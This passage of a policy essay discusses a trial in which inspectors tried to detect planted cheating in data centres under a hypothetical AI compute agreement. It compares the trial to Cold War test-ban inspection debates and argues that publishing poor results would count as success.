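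Whether ten out of twelve is good enough for an agreement is a political question. Daley recalls that in early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. Governments could learn from the exercise how much uncertainty they would face, at least on a small scale. They would learn little from it about a data centre with 100,000 chips, and it would not help them with one that a state had kept secret.

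The consortium would be doing its job even if the inspectors missed most of the cheating, as long as the members published the reasons and did better in the second year. It would be failing if a government or company stopped the members from publishing a bad result. The most encouraging outcome would be for American and Chinese teams to repeat the exercise in their own data centres, with their own cheats, and get similar results.
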